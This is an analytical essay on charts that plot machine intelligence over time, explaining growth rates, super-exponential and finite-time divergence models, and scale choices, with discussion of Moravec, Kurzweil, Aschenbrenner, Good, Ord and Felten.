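# Charts of Machine Intelligence over Time and the Argument for a Vertical Asymptote after Human Level

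## The chart and the argument it carries

A recurring chart in writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) plots machine intelligence against calendar years, with a horizontal line marking human level. The curve stays near the bottom for decades, then climbs past human level and soon afterwards turns almost straight up. Such a curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, and rises above every finite level before the date that line marks. Taken literally, the chart is a forecast that machine intelligence will become infinite in a particular year.

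Writers often call that year the singularity. *FAI FAQ draft*, a draft FAQ answer about "Friendly AI", gives three meanings of the word: an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own intelligence in a runaway loop; an event horizon, past which humans cannot predict events; and accelerating change in technology at large. Only the intelligence explosion explains why the curve would turn upward at human level. Machines that can do the research that improves machines will speed up their own improvement, because each improvement makes them better at that research.

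Published versions of the chart differ a good deal in how much of the curve is based on measurement, and reading them takes a little arithmetic.

### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic axis

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time divided by its current level. If a computer does 100 units of work this year and its successor does 135 next year, the growth rate is 35% a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, which is about 2.3 years at a steady 35% and one year at 100%. Growth at a constant rate has a constant doubling time and is called exponential growth.

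Equal distances on an ordinary axis stand for equal amounts, while on a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. In the table below, quantity A doubles every two years throughout. Quantity B does the same until year 4 and then doubles every year.

| Year | A | Height of A on a logarithmic axis (powers of ten) | B | Height of B on a logarithmic axis (powers of ten) |
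|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.9 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.2 | 64 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.5 | 256 | 2.4 |

A grows at 41% a year, so it gains the same height in every row and its line is straight on the logarithmic axis. B's growth rate jumps from 41% to 100% at year 4, and its line bends upward there.

On an ordinary axis, both quantities look like the famous curve. Half of A's height in year 10 comes from the last two years, and the same would be true of its final height if the table stopped at year 8 or ran to year 100. An exponential on an ordinary axis always seems to take off just before the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is, so a steep finish is not evidence that the growth rate has risen. An upward bend on a logarithmic axis is evidence of a rising growth rate, but not of an asymptote, because some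 curves bend upward forever and stay finite at every date.

### Computing power per dollar

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published one of the versions with the most data. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) plots the computing power that $1,000 would buy, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with a thousandfold increase between major divisions, and the points still bend upward. Power per dollar rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Moravec estimated that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

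Moravec based his figure for the human brain on the retina, which by his estimate detects edges and motion in about ten images a second, each of a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching a retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. He checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the match is consistent with the estimate but does little to test it.

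The plot shows data up to 1997 and extrapolation after that. The brain's place on it is a single estimate, calculated with one conversion factor. *Power and Presence*, a chapter of Moravec's 1998 book, puts the personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS, about twenty doublings short of the brain. Computers would close that gap by 2017 if their power doubled every year, by 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and by 2037 if it doubled every two years. Moravec forecast that they would do so in the 2020s.

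Moravec also noted that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because the money available for each machine fell as fast as the price of computation. This limits what the plot can show about AI, since it tracks computing power per dollar rather than the power of the computers that AI researchers used.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil built a general theory on the same measure, arguing that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. He had expected the computers he plotted to form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but they curved upward. In *The Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, he put the doubling time of computer speed per unit cost at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966,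 and one year at the time of writing. Moravec also sees acceleration, but has the two-year doublings lasting through the 1970s.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity is Near*, puts one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and the whole human race at 10^26. Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is 10^14 instructions per second, a hundred times less. At one doubling a year, that difference changes the date by less than seven years. Kurzweil extends the curve to machine intelligence billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before the middle of this century.

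Neither man's data show a change at the human level. The points curve through the whole twentieth century, when human engineers designed the machines, and an extrapolation of that curve passes the human level at the pace it had already reached. The sharp turn just above that level must come from something other than the data.

### Drawn curves, and a chart of effective compute

Some versions of the chart are drawn without any data. The takeoff figure in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, is a schematic curve. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared computers with estimates of the brain's processing power and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

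Tim Urban brought the idea to a much larger public with *The AI Revolution* (2015), a two-part essay on the blog Wait But Why. In a passage highlighted by Kottke (2015) in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, Urban describes an AI system at the level of a "village idiot" that works to improve its own intelligence. It reaches the level of Einstein, where the work is easier, and makes bigger leaps at shorter intervals. The two human levels are points on an imagined scale. Urban gives no unit for the distance between them, and the passage includes no measurement of how long any leap takes. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought Urban's posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. He generally agreed with them but corrected many details.

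Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the AI company OpenAI, returned to quantities that people can at least estimate. The main chart in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, shows the effective compute behind OpenAI's models. Effective compute is the number of operations used to train a model, multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts as ten times more compute. He measures effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

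Aschenbrenner relied on public estimates for the years from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that raw computation grew roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times. Aschenbrenner added one to two orders of magnitude for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He inferred the algorithmic gains from prices and published methods because the companies had stopped publishing their own figures. For the four years after GPT-4, he projected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude (a thousandfold to a millionfold), with a best guess of about 5. He also expected large gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step, but left them off the chart because he could not put them on the same scale.

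The chart has a second vertical scale, with GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary schooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high schooler. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus immediately objected in *AGI by 2027?* (2024) that the relation between the two scales is arbitrary and that the double axis presupposes its conclusion. He also called every data point imaginary, which goes too far for effective compute, where the points are rough estimates of something real. The criticism is fair for the school ages, because Aschenbrenner matched them to the models by impression, and Aschenbrenner himself calls the comparison with human intelligence flawed. The step from "five more orders of magnitude" to "as capable as an AI researcher" depends on the school ages, the weaker of the two scales.

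Up to 2027 this chart has no vertical turn either. Aschenbrenner asks his readers to believe in "straight lines on a graph", and a straight line on a logarithmic axis is ordinary exponential growth. The turn comes in the chapter of Situational Awareness titled *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, where he supposes that AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, which is roughly what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that companies run the equivalent of 100 million of them. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, doubling roughly every seven months. He thinks the automated researchers could fit a decade of that progress, five orders of magnitude or more, into a year or less. The doubling time would then be about three weeks. This steeper stretch is an estimate that assumes machines have taken over the research, and no part of it is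 data or the continuation of a trend.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner opens that second part with a quotation from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make. The fuller version of the passage on Bookmate includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under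 control".

Good's argument is short because it rests mostly on his definition. A machine that beats every human at everything intellectual must also beat them at designing machines. But Good does not say how much better each machine will be than its designer or how long each design will take, and the shape of the chart depends on both. If each generation is a slightly smaller advance than the last, the sequence can rise well above human level and then flatten out. Good's phrase "left far behind", describing humans, fits that outcome as well as it fits an asymptote.

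organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes Good's judgement that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. The failed forecast counts against his sense of the timing, but it doesn't affect the inference about what would happen after such a machine was built.

### The five premises

To get from Good's inference to the vertical line on the chart takes five premises:

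1. Machine intelligence can be placed on one scale.
2. It will reach human level on that scale.
3. Machines will then do the research that improves machines.
4. The growth rate of machine intelligence will therefore rise with the level already reached.
5. It will rise fast enough for the curve to diverge at a finite date, that is, to pass every finite level before some fixed moment.

Good and Moravec both charted machine intelligence, but they also give reasons to doubt the first premise. Good wrote that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and humans the advantage in imagination. Moravec, who put houseflies, chess computers and people on one scale of MIPS, noted that a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS. Machines passed that mark long ago, but an estimate based on the size of the brain puts the human level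 100 trillion times higher. He pictured human abilities as a landscape under a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. In this picture, machines reach human level at different times for different abilities, so no single line marks the human level.

On the second premise, Moravec's and Kurzweil's plots concern hardware, and Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS assumes very efficient programs that someone still has to write. Aschenbrenner's projection covers training compute and algorithms, and uses school ages to translate them into levels of ability.

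A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* objected to the word "then" in the third premise, pointing out that humans had not designed computers unaided for decades. The commenter argued that automation takes over the work gradually, which gives a different growth curve from one in which computers reach human level and suddenly take off. Moravec's history partly supports this, since engineers automated more and more of the steps in computer design as workstations became cheap. On this account, some feedback was already at work well below human level, and the chart's sharp corner is an artefact of treating the handover as a single event. Aschenbrenner answers part of the objection by observing that if machines do 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, so most of the acceleration arrives late, when the last human tasks are automated. He allowed a couple of years for this last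 stage.

His numbers also show a large gap between the third premise and the fourth. He assumes about a million times more research effort and expects about ten times faster progress. He attributes most of the difference to limited computing power, because the automated researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than the human ones had. Tenfold is still a large rise in the growth rate, but it depends on his judgement of how well the automated researchers would use those chips. A reader who finds that judgement too generous or too cautious could draw a very different curve.

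The fifth premise does not follow from the fourth. Suppose machine intelligence grows by 10% in the first year, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. The growth rate rises forever, but each year multiplies the level by a finite number, so the level is finite in every year. The curve has a vertical asymptote only if intelligence doubles infinitely many times in a finite period, as it would if each doubling took half as long as the one before. Good gives no argument that this would happen. Under Kurzweil's exponentially growing growth rate, the level also stays finite at every date.

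Aschenbrenner gives up the fifth premise. He writes that the burst of progress "can't be indefinitely self-sustaining", and he expects diminishing returns to slow it after some number of orders of magnitude. He still regards the period as extremely dangerous. He thinks that even a finite gain, such as a hundred-thousandfold increase in effective compute within a year, could produce systems far more capable than any human expert, give their owner a decisive military advantage and spread rapid change from AI research into the rest of science. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges it expects from such a period. A government with a year to respond to them would face the same difficulty whether or not the curve later flattened, so showing that the asymptote is impossible would refute the fifth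 premise without removing the danger.

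## Exponential growth, faster growth and infinity at a finite date

People often describe the chart as showing that machine intelligence grows, that its growth accelerates, and that the acceleration itself increases. Ordinary exponential growth has all three properties. If a level A follows A = e^(kt), where t is time, k is a constant growth rate and e is about 2.718, then the speed of growth is k times A, the acceleration is k^2 times A, and the acceleration increases at a rate of k^3 times A. All three rise as A rises.

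A curve can also fit the description while growing more slowly than any exponential. If A = t^4, the speed is 4t^3, the acceleration is 12t^2 and the acceleration grows at a rate of 24t. All three rise forever, but the growth rate of A, 4/t, falls from 40% a year in year 10 to 4% in year 100. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "straightened" by taking the log?*, a teaching page from the University of Maryland, works through the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. Each step is bigger than the last, but the factor from one number to the next falls from 4 to 1.44, so the squares grow more slowly than an exponential that starts with the same factor.

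Growth is faster than exponential when its rate rises or, equivalently, when its doubling time shrinks. If the rate climbs from 35% a year towards a ceiling of 100%, the line on a logarithmic axis bends upward for a while, then straightens into a steeper exponential. In super-exponential growth the rate has no ceiling, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential.

### Why an exponential has no knee

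Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". A blog post, *singularity is near* (2005), quotes the sentence and objects that exponential curves have no knee. They are scale-free, so the apparent knee moves with the right-hand edge of the plot.

Moving forward one doubling time along an exponential curve multiplies every value by two. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, and one plot shows years 0 to 20 while another shows years 80 to 100. If each vertical axis runs from zero to the highest value in its plot, the two curves are identical, although the levels in the later plot are about a trillion times higher. The curve seems to take off where it passes a tenth of the full height, which happens in year 13 in the first plot and year 93 in the second.

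Defining the knee geometrically, as the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees, doesn't help because that point depends on the units. Counting computer operations in thousands instead of ones moves it by about ten doublings, or 20 years for this quantity.

Hyperbolic growth has no knee either. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) compares the growth rates of exponential and hyperbolic curves and finds that the hyperbola's rate rises steadily, with no unusual acceleration at any time. The only special date on a hyperbola is the date of its asymptote. A curve has a real corner at human level only if its growth rate changes there, as quantity B's did in year 4 of the earlier table. Machines taking over AI research might cause such a change.

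### One equation for slower and faster growth

Models of the research feedback often make the speed of progress depend on the level already reached. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with the form that economists typically use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant, and r is the returns exponent. Doubling A multiplies this speed by 2^r. In models of research, r reflects both the extra work that better AI systems can do and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

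To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and add up the changes over time. If A starts at A0 and r is not exactly 1, the result is

A^(1−r) = A0^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

The table gives the solution for several values of r when A starts at 1.

| r | A at time t | Growth rate | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Date of divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + kt | falls | 2 times as long | none |
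| 0.5 | (1 + kt/2)^2 | falls | 1.41 times as long | none |
| 1 | e^(kt) | constant | the same | none |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − kt/2)^2 | rises | 0.71 times as long | 2/k |
| 2 | 1/(1 − kt) | rises | half as long | 1/k |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, though growth can still be very fast by everyday standards. With r = 0.999, A eventually grows roughly as t^1000, but exponential growth at any rate overtakes it in the end. When r is negative, A grows more slowly than a straight line.

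When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 2. The denominator in the formula shrinks to zero at a definite moment, and A passes every finite level before then. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* notes that this happens whenever the growth rate rises with any positive power of the level.

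If g is the growth rate at the start, the curve diverges after 1/((r−1)g) years. Suppose g is 0.35 a year, which compounds to about 42% over a full year and would double the level in about two years if it stayed constant. With r = 2, the curve diverges in 2.9 years. With r = 1.1 it takes 29 years, and with r = 1.01 it takes nearly 290. All three curves have a vertical asymptote, but the last is too far away to matter much to a forecast of the next few decades. For such a forecast, how far r exceeds 1 matters as much as whether it exceeds 1.

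Among these power laws, growth is exponential only when r is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge case, because with any other value of r the growth is no longer exponential. Every super-exponential curve in this family has r above 1 and therefore has a vertical asymptote. Ord argues that a rising growth rate doesn't always lead to an asymptote, though a reader of the economic models could easily conclude that it does. He objects that this conclusion depends on the choice of a power law, and that other equations linking the level to the speed don't support it.

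### The blow-up condition

Replace kA^r with any function f(A) that gives the speed of growth at each level. Ord's test for divergence asks how long the climb to infinity takes. At level A the speed is f(A), so a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A0 to infinity gives the time of the whole climb:

t* = the integral of 1/f(A) from A0 to infinity

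If this sum is finite, a requirement Ord calls the blow-up condition, A passes every finite level by the date t*. If the sum is infinite, A is finite at every date, however fast it grows. The speed must also stay above zero at every level on the way, or A stops growing.

For the power laws, as expected, the integral of 1/A^r is finite when r is above 1 and infinite when r is 1 or less. Another case is f(A) = A ln A, where ln A is the natural logarithm, the power to which e must be raised to give A. The growth rate is f(A)/A, or ln A, which increases without bound, so the growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln(ln A), which also increases without bound, though extremely slowly, so A takes infinitely long to reach infinity. Ord's solution is A0 raised to the power e^t, which is a double exponential, meaning an exponential of an exponential.

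The power laws therefore leave out curves that grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date. Multiplying the growth rate A ln A by another logarithm, to get A · ln A · ln(ln A), produces a triple exponential, and further logarithms produce still faster curves that also remain finite. But raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the curve diverge at a finite date. Squaring the logarithm in A ln A, for example, gives A(ln A)^2, which produces a vertical asymptote.

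Not every diverging curve is a hyperbola, and Ord gives two counterexamples. The curve from f(A) = A(ln A)^2 outgrows every hyperbola near its asymptote, yet spreads its growth more evenly over the time before. The curve from f(A) = e^A lags behind every hyperbola until the last instant, but still reaches infinity at a finite date. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) also count it as a singularity when the slope becomes infinite while the level stays finite. On the chart, such a curve would turn vertical for a moment at a finite height.

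In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, while in Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek adopt both terms in their survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*. Aghion and colleagues read the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and Kurzweil as expecting Type I. They also credit Good with the idea of infinite intelligence in finite time, though his famous passage does not go that far.

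Their simplest Type I case is an economy in which machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate. Output then grows at the rate of technological progress plus a term proportional to the level of technology. Because that level rises exponentially, the growth rate of output does too, and output follows roughly a double exponential. If machines also take over producing ideas, output in the same kind of model can become infinite at a finite date.

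Ord describes a way A ln A could arise, so it may be more than a mathematical curiosity, even though it lies so close to the boundary. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from each other's work. Total progress is then proportional to A ln A. Kurzweil had already argued for this form along the same lines in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, and he preferred it partly because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world.

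Ord concedes that super-exponential growth without an asymptote is a narrow class in equations of this kind. Even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of it. He thinks the class becomes far more important in models that treat research as a series of rounds that each take time, because it is then the normal case.

### Three curves from the same start

Suppose an exponential and a hyperbola both start at 1 with the same initial growth rate, k = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 a year. The exponential is e^(kt), which doubles every two years. The hyperbola is 1/(1 − kt), which is the case r = 2.

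The double exponential is exp(e^(kt) − 1), where exp(x) means e^x. It solves dA/dt = kA(1 + ln A), a slight variant of Ord's equation. The variant is needed because ln 1 = 0, so a quantity that starts at 1 would never grow if dA/dt were proportional to A ln A.

| Years | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
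| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 34 |
| 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.7 | diverged |
| 6 | 8 | 1,097 | |
| 10 | 32 | 3 × 10^13 | |

After two years, the curves are still close enough that a rough measurement might not distinguish them. The hyperbola passes every finite level as it approaches its asymptote at 1/k, or 2.885 years, and after that date the formula gives negative values, which have no meaning here. The double exponential stays finite at every date, but by year 10 it is about a trillion times higher than the exponential.

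The doubling times explain the difference.

| Doubling | Exponential (years) | Double exponential (years) | Hyperbola (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 4 to 8 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 8 to 16 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 16 to 32 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The doubling times of both faster curves shrink towards zero. The hyperbola's doubling time halves with each doubling, so the total never exceeds 2.9 years. The double exponential's doubling time shrinks more and more gradually. Its hundredth doubling takes about ten days and later ones take less, but the doubling times shrink roughly like the terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose sum grows without limit. A curve can therefore stay finite at every date even if its doubling time falls towards zero.

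The same contrast appears in how long each curve takes to reach very high levels. The double exponential reaches 10^10 after 9.2 years, 10^100 after 15.7 and 10^1000 after 22.3. Each tenfold increase in the exponent adds about 6.6 years, so reaching an infinite level would take infinitely long. On the hyperbola, each tenfold increase in the level takes a tenth as long as the one before.

### What a stretch of data can settle

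In the table, the hyperbola and the double exponential differ by about 0.1% after six months and 1% after a year. A year of measurements would have to be very precise to distinguish the two curves, and some standard tests would give the wrong answer.

One such test is to take the reciprocal of each level, which is 1 divided by that level. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) explains that if the growth is hyperbolic, the reciprocals form a straight line that falls to zero at the asymptote, provided the data are good and cover a sufficiently large range.

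A double exponential has no vertical asymptote, but a short run of its data can appear to have one. Its reciprocals here are 1 at the start, 0.828 after six months and 0.661 after a year, which lie nearly on a straight line. Extending a line through the first and last points would wrongly predict an asymptote at 2.9 years, where the line reaches zero.

Measuring r directly has the same problem. One can estimate the local r at any point on a curve as the percentage by which the speed rises when the level rises by 1%. For the double exponential, the local r is 1 + 1/(1 + ln A), which is always above 1. It is 2 at the start, 1.5 after two years and 1.03 after ten. An analyst who puts the current growth rate and the current r into the formula for the date of divergence will get 2.9 years from now, whatever year it is, so the predicted date keeps moving later.

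Ord gives a monthly version of the earlier case, in which growth of 10%, 20% and 30% a year never diverges. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the level after t months is e^(0.05t^2) times the starting level, treating the percentages as continuous rates. That is about 1,300 times the starting level after one year and about 3 trillion times after two, but it is finite at every date. A reader of the economic models might mistake the first few growth rates for the start of a hyperbola.

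The formula for the date of divergence is misleading here too. In month 3 it predicts an asymptote in month 6, in month 6 it predicts one in month 12, and in month 12 it predicts one in month 24. The predicted time remaining always equals the time since the process began.

A curve can also have an asymptote that the data don't show. Suppose a system follows r = 1 until it has improved a millionfold and r = 2 from then on. Measurements made before the change would fit a plain exponential, yet the curve diverges at a finite date. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels the system has already reached. Faster growth over one range can make up for slow growth over another.

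Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about testing. They propose that companies and regulators estimate the local r, which they call p, from records of computing power, electricity use and benchmark scores, and use the result to support or reject the prospect of runaway growth. They correctly show that if the speed of improvement is at least aI^p, where I is capability, a is a positive constant and p is above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, and they give a latest possible value for that date. But the inequality must hold with the same a and p at every future level of capability. A double exponential has a local p above 1 everywhere but never becomes infinite, because its p keeps falling towards 1. A record of past values can't establish that the inequality will hold at future levels, so Ord is right on this point.

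He still treats a local r above 1 as some evidence for divergence, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. The trend in r is also informative, since r would stay at 2 for the hyperbola in the example but fall for the double exponential. But real measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy, and when r is close to 1, a tiny difference in its value determines whether growth diverges.

Exponential growth is also hard to distinguish in real data from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) fits both kinds of curve to the same records of population and carbon dioxide. In one comparison, the squared error of the curve that reaches infinity was 12% lower than that of the exponential, which is a weak basis for choosing between them.

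*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that many different diverging curves fit its data about equally well, with errors that differ by a few percent at most. It therefore fixes the date of the asymptote first, then checks whether the data form a straight line when plotted against the time left until that date. This makes the estimate of the exponent more stable, but the method assumes from the start that an asymptote exists.

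Growth that eventually stops can also look exponential at first. Ord mentions the S-shaped logistic curve, which follows dA/dt = kA − kA^2/K and levels off at a ceiling K. When A is 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is only 1% below that of a pure exponential, a difference few measurements of AI would detect.

A recent dispute over AI progress depends on this resemblance. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its researchers fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of leading models from 2019 onwards and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The curve accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

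Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 of the same models, the latest from November 2025. Their curve passed its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, in June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This gap is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it appears, because METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives early and late models equal weight, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves, where the few longest ones dominate the error. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, regard continued exponential growth as plausible, and write that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

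They also offer a reason why a series of S-curves might look exponential. They assume that overall capability is the product of several technologies, each of which improves quickly and then levels off. They prove that this product grows exponentially at first, keeps growing at a declining rate as one technology after another slows, and flattens only after the last has passed its inflection point. They apply this to two technologies, the base language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step, and estimate that the first passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. In their model, whether growth continues after that depends on whether a new breakthrough takes over from reasoning, and the 15 past data points contain no information about that.

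## What the vertical axis measures

Calculating a growth rate, a doubling time or the returns exponent r for machine intelligence requires numbers on the vertical axis. The first premise, that machine intelligence fits on one scale, is supposed to supply them. Ord points out that people disagree about what intelligence is, so they may rank the same systems differently. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On his view, a system that needs far more data than a rival to reach the same skill is less intelligent. Even people who agreed on a complete ranking would have to decide what number to give each system, a problem Ord thinks is much less widely recognised.

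### Rankings and amounts

Suppose someone builds five machines, one a year, and everyone agrees that each is more intelligent than the last. Here are three ways to number them.

| Machine | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Third | 3 | 8 | 0.875 |
| Fourth | 4 | 16 | 0.938 |
| Fifth | 5 | 32 | 0.969 |

All three scales put the machines in the right order. But progress is a straight line on scale 1, an exponential on scale 2 and a curve that flattens out below 1 on scale 3. The fifth machine is five times as intelligent as the first on scale 1, sixteen times on scale 2 and not quite twice on scale 3, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer any of these answers.

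"Twice as heavy" has a meaning because two one-kilogram weights balance one two-kilogram weight. A scale of intelligence needs a comparable fact to fix the size of its steps.

### Linear or exponential progress in chess

Chess players have been rated on the numerical Elo scale for decades. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% against them, counting a draw as half a win. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used Elo ratings to question the intelligence explosion, in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. His graph of the ratings of chess programs was almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing capacity and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially, so playing skill had apparently grown only linearly in response.

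Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If the speed of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the intelligence already reached, then intelligence after time T grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten, who had studied the theory of how results scale with computing resources, found such diminishing returns very plausible.

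Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that the mathematics allows either description. He defined a rating called ExpElo as the exponential of the Elo rating. It predicts the same game results as Elo, using the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference, and on this scale chess programs improved exponentially. He still considered Elo the more natural measure because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the U.S. Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

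Ord gives the readers' objection a firmer basis. He notes that Elo is the logarithm of a more fundamental quantity, playing strength in the Bradley-Terry model. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them, so a player twice as strong as an opponent has odds of two to one. Under the usual Elo formula, a gain of 400 points multiplies strength by ten and a gain of 100 points multiplies it by 1.78, which gives the 64% above. Felten put the historical pace at about 50 points a year, which is exponential growth in strength of 33% a year, doubling every 2.4 years.

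Ord's reply removes Felten's evidence that progress in chess was linear, since the same games fit both a linear and an exponential description. Ord says only that it is unclear which description is best, and the reply does not show that progress was exponential. Felten's appeal to chess officials doesn't settle the matter either, because the officials chose how to group players into classes, and a player who moves up a class may not gain the same amount of skill each time.

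Felten's comparison between inputs and results holds despite the objection, because it doesn't depend on the choice of scale. By his figures, computing power doubled every 18 months, and chess programs gained about 75 Elo points in that time. A new program would therefore score about 61% against one 18 months older. Each gain of that size took another doubling of computing power, along with better algorithms.

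Felten's extension to machine design depends on the scale. Let A be intelligence, and suppose that a machine's ability to design other machines is ln A. If design work adds to A at that rate, then dA/dt = ln A and growth is barely faster than linear, as he says. If it adds to ln A at that rate, then ln A grows exponentially and A grows as a double exponential. Neither curve diverges at a finite date, but the second grows far faster, and a graph of chess ratings can't show which would apply to AI research.

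Felten also expected chess progress to level off soon on both scales, because no program can do better than perfect play. A player that chooses a wrong move 1% of the time in 50-move games errs about once every two games, so by his simplified count it plays perfectly in half of them. Against a perfect opponent, it would score half the points in those games and at worst lose the rest. It would therefore score at least 25% overall, which corresponds to a rating no more than about 200 Elo points below perfect play. The best programs were then rated about 3400 to 3500, and he cited research suggesting that perfect play would rate about 3600.

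### Computing power and effective compute

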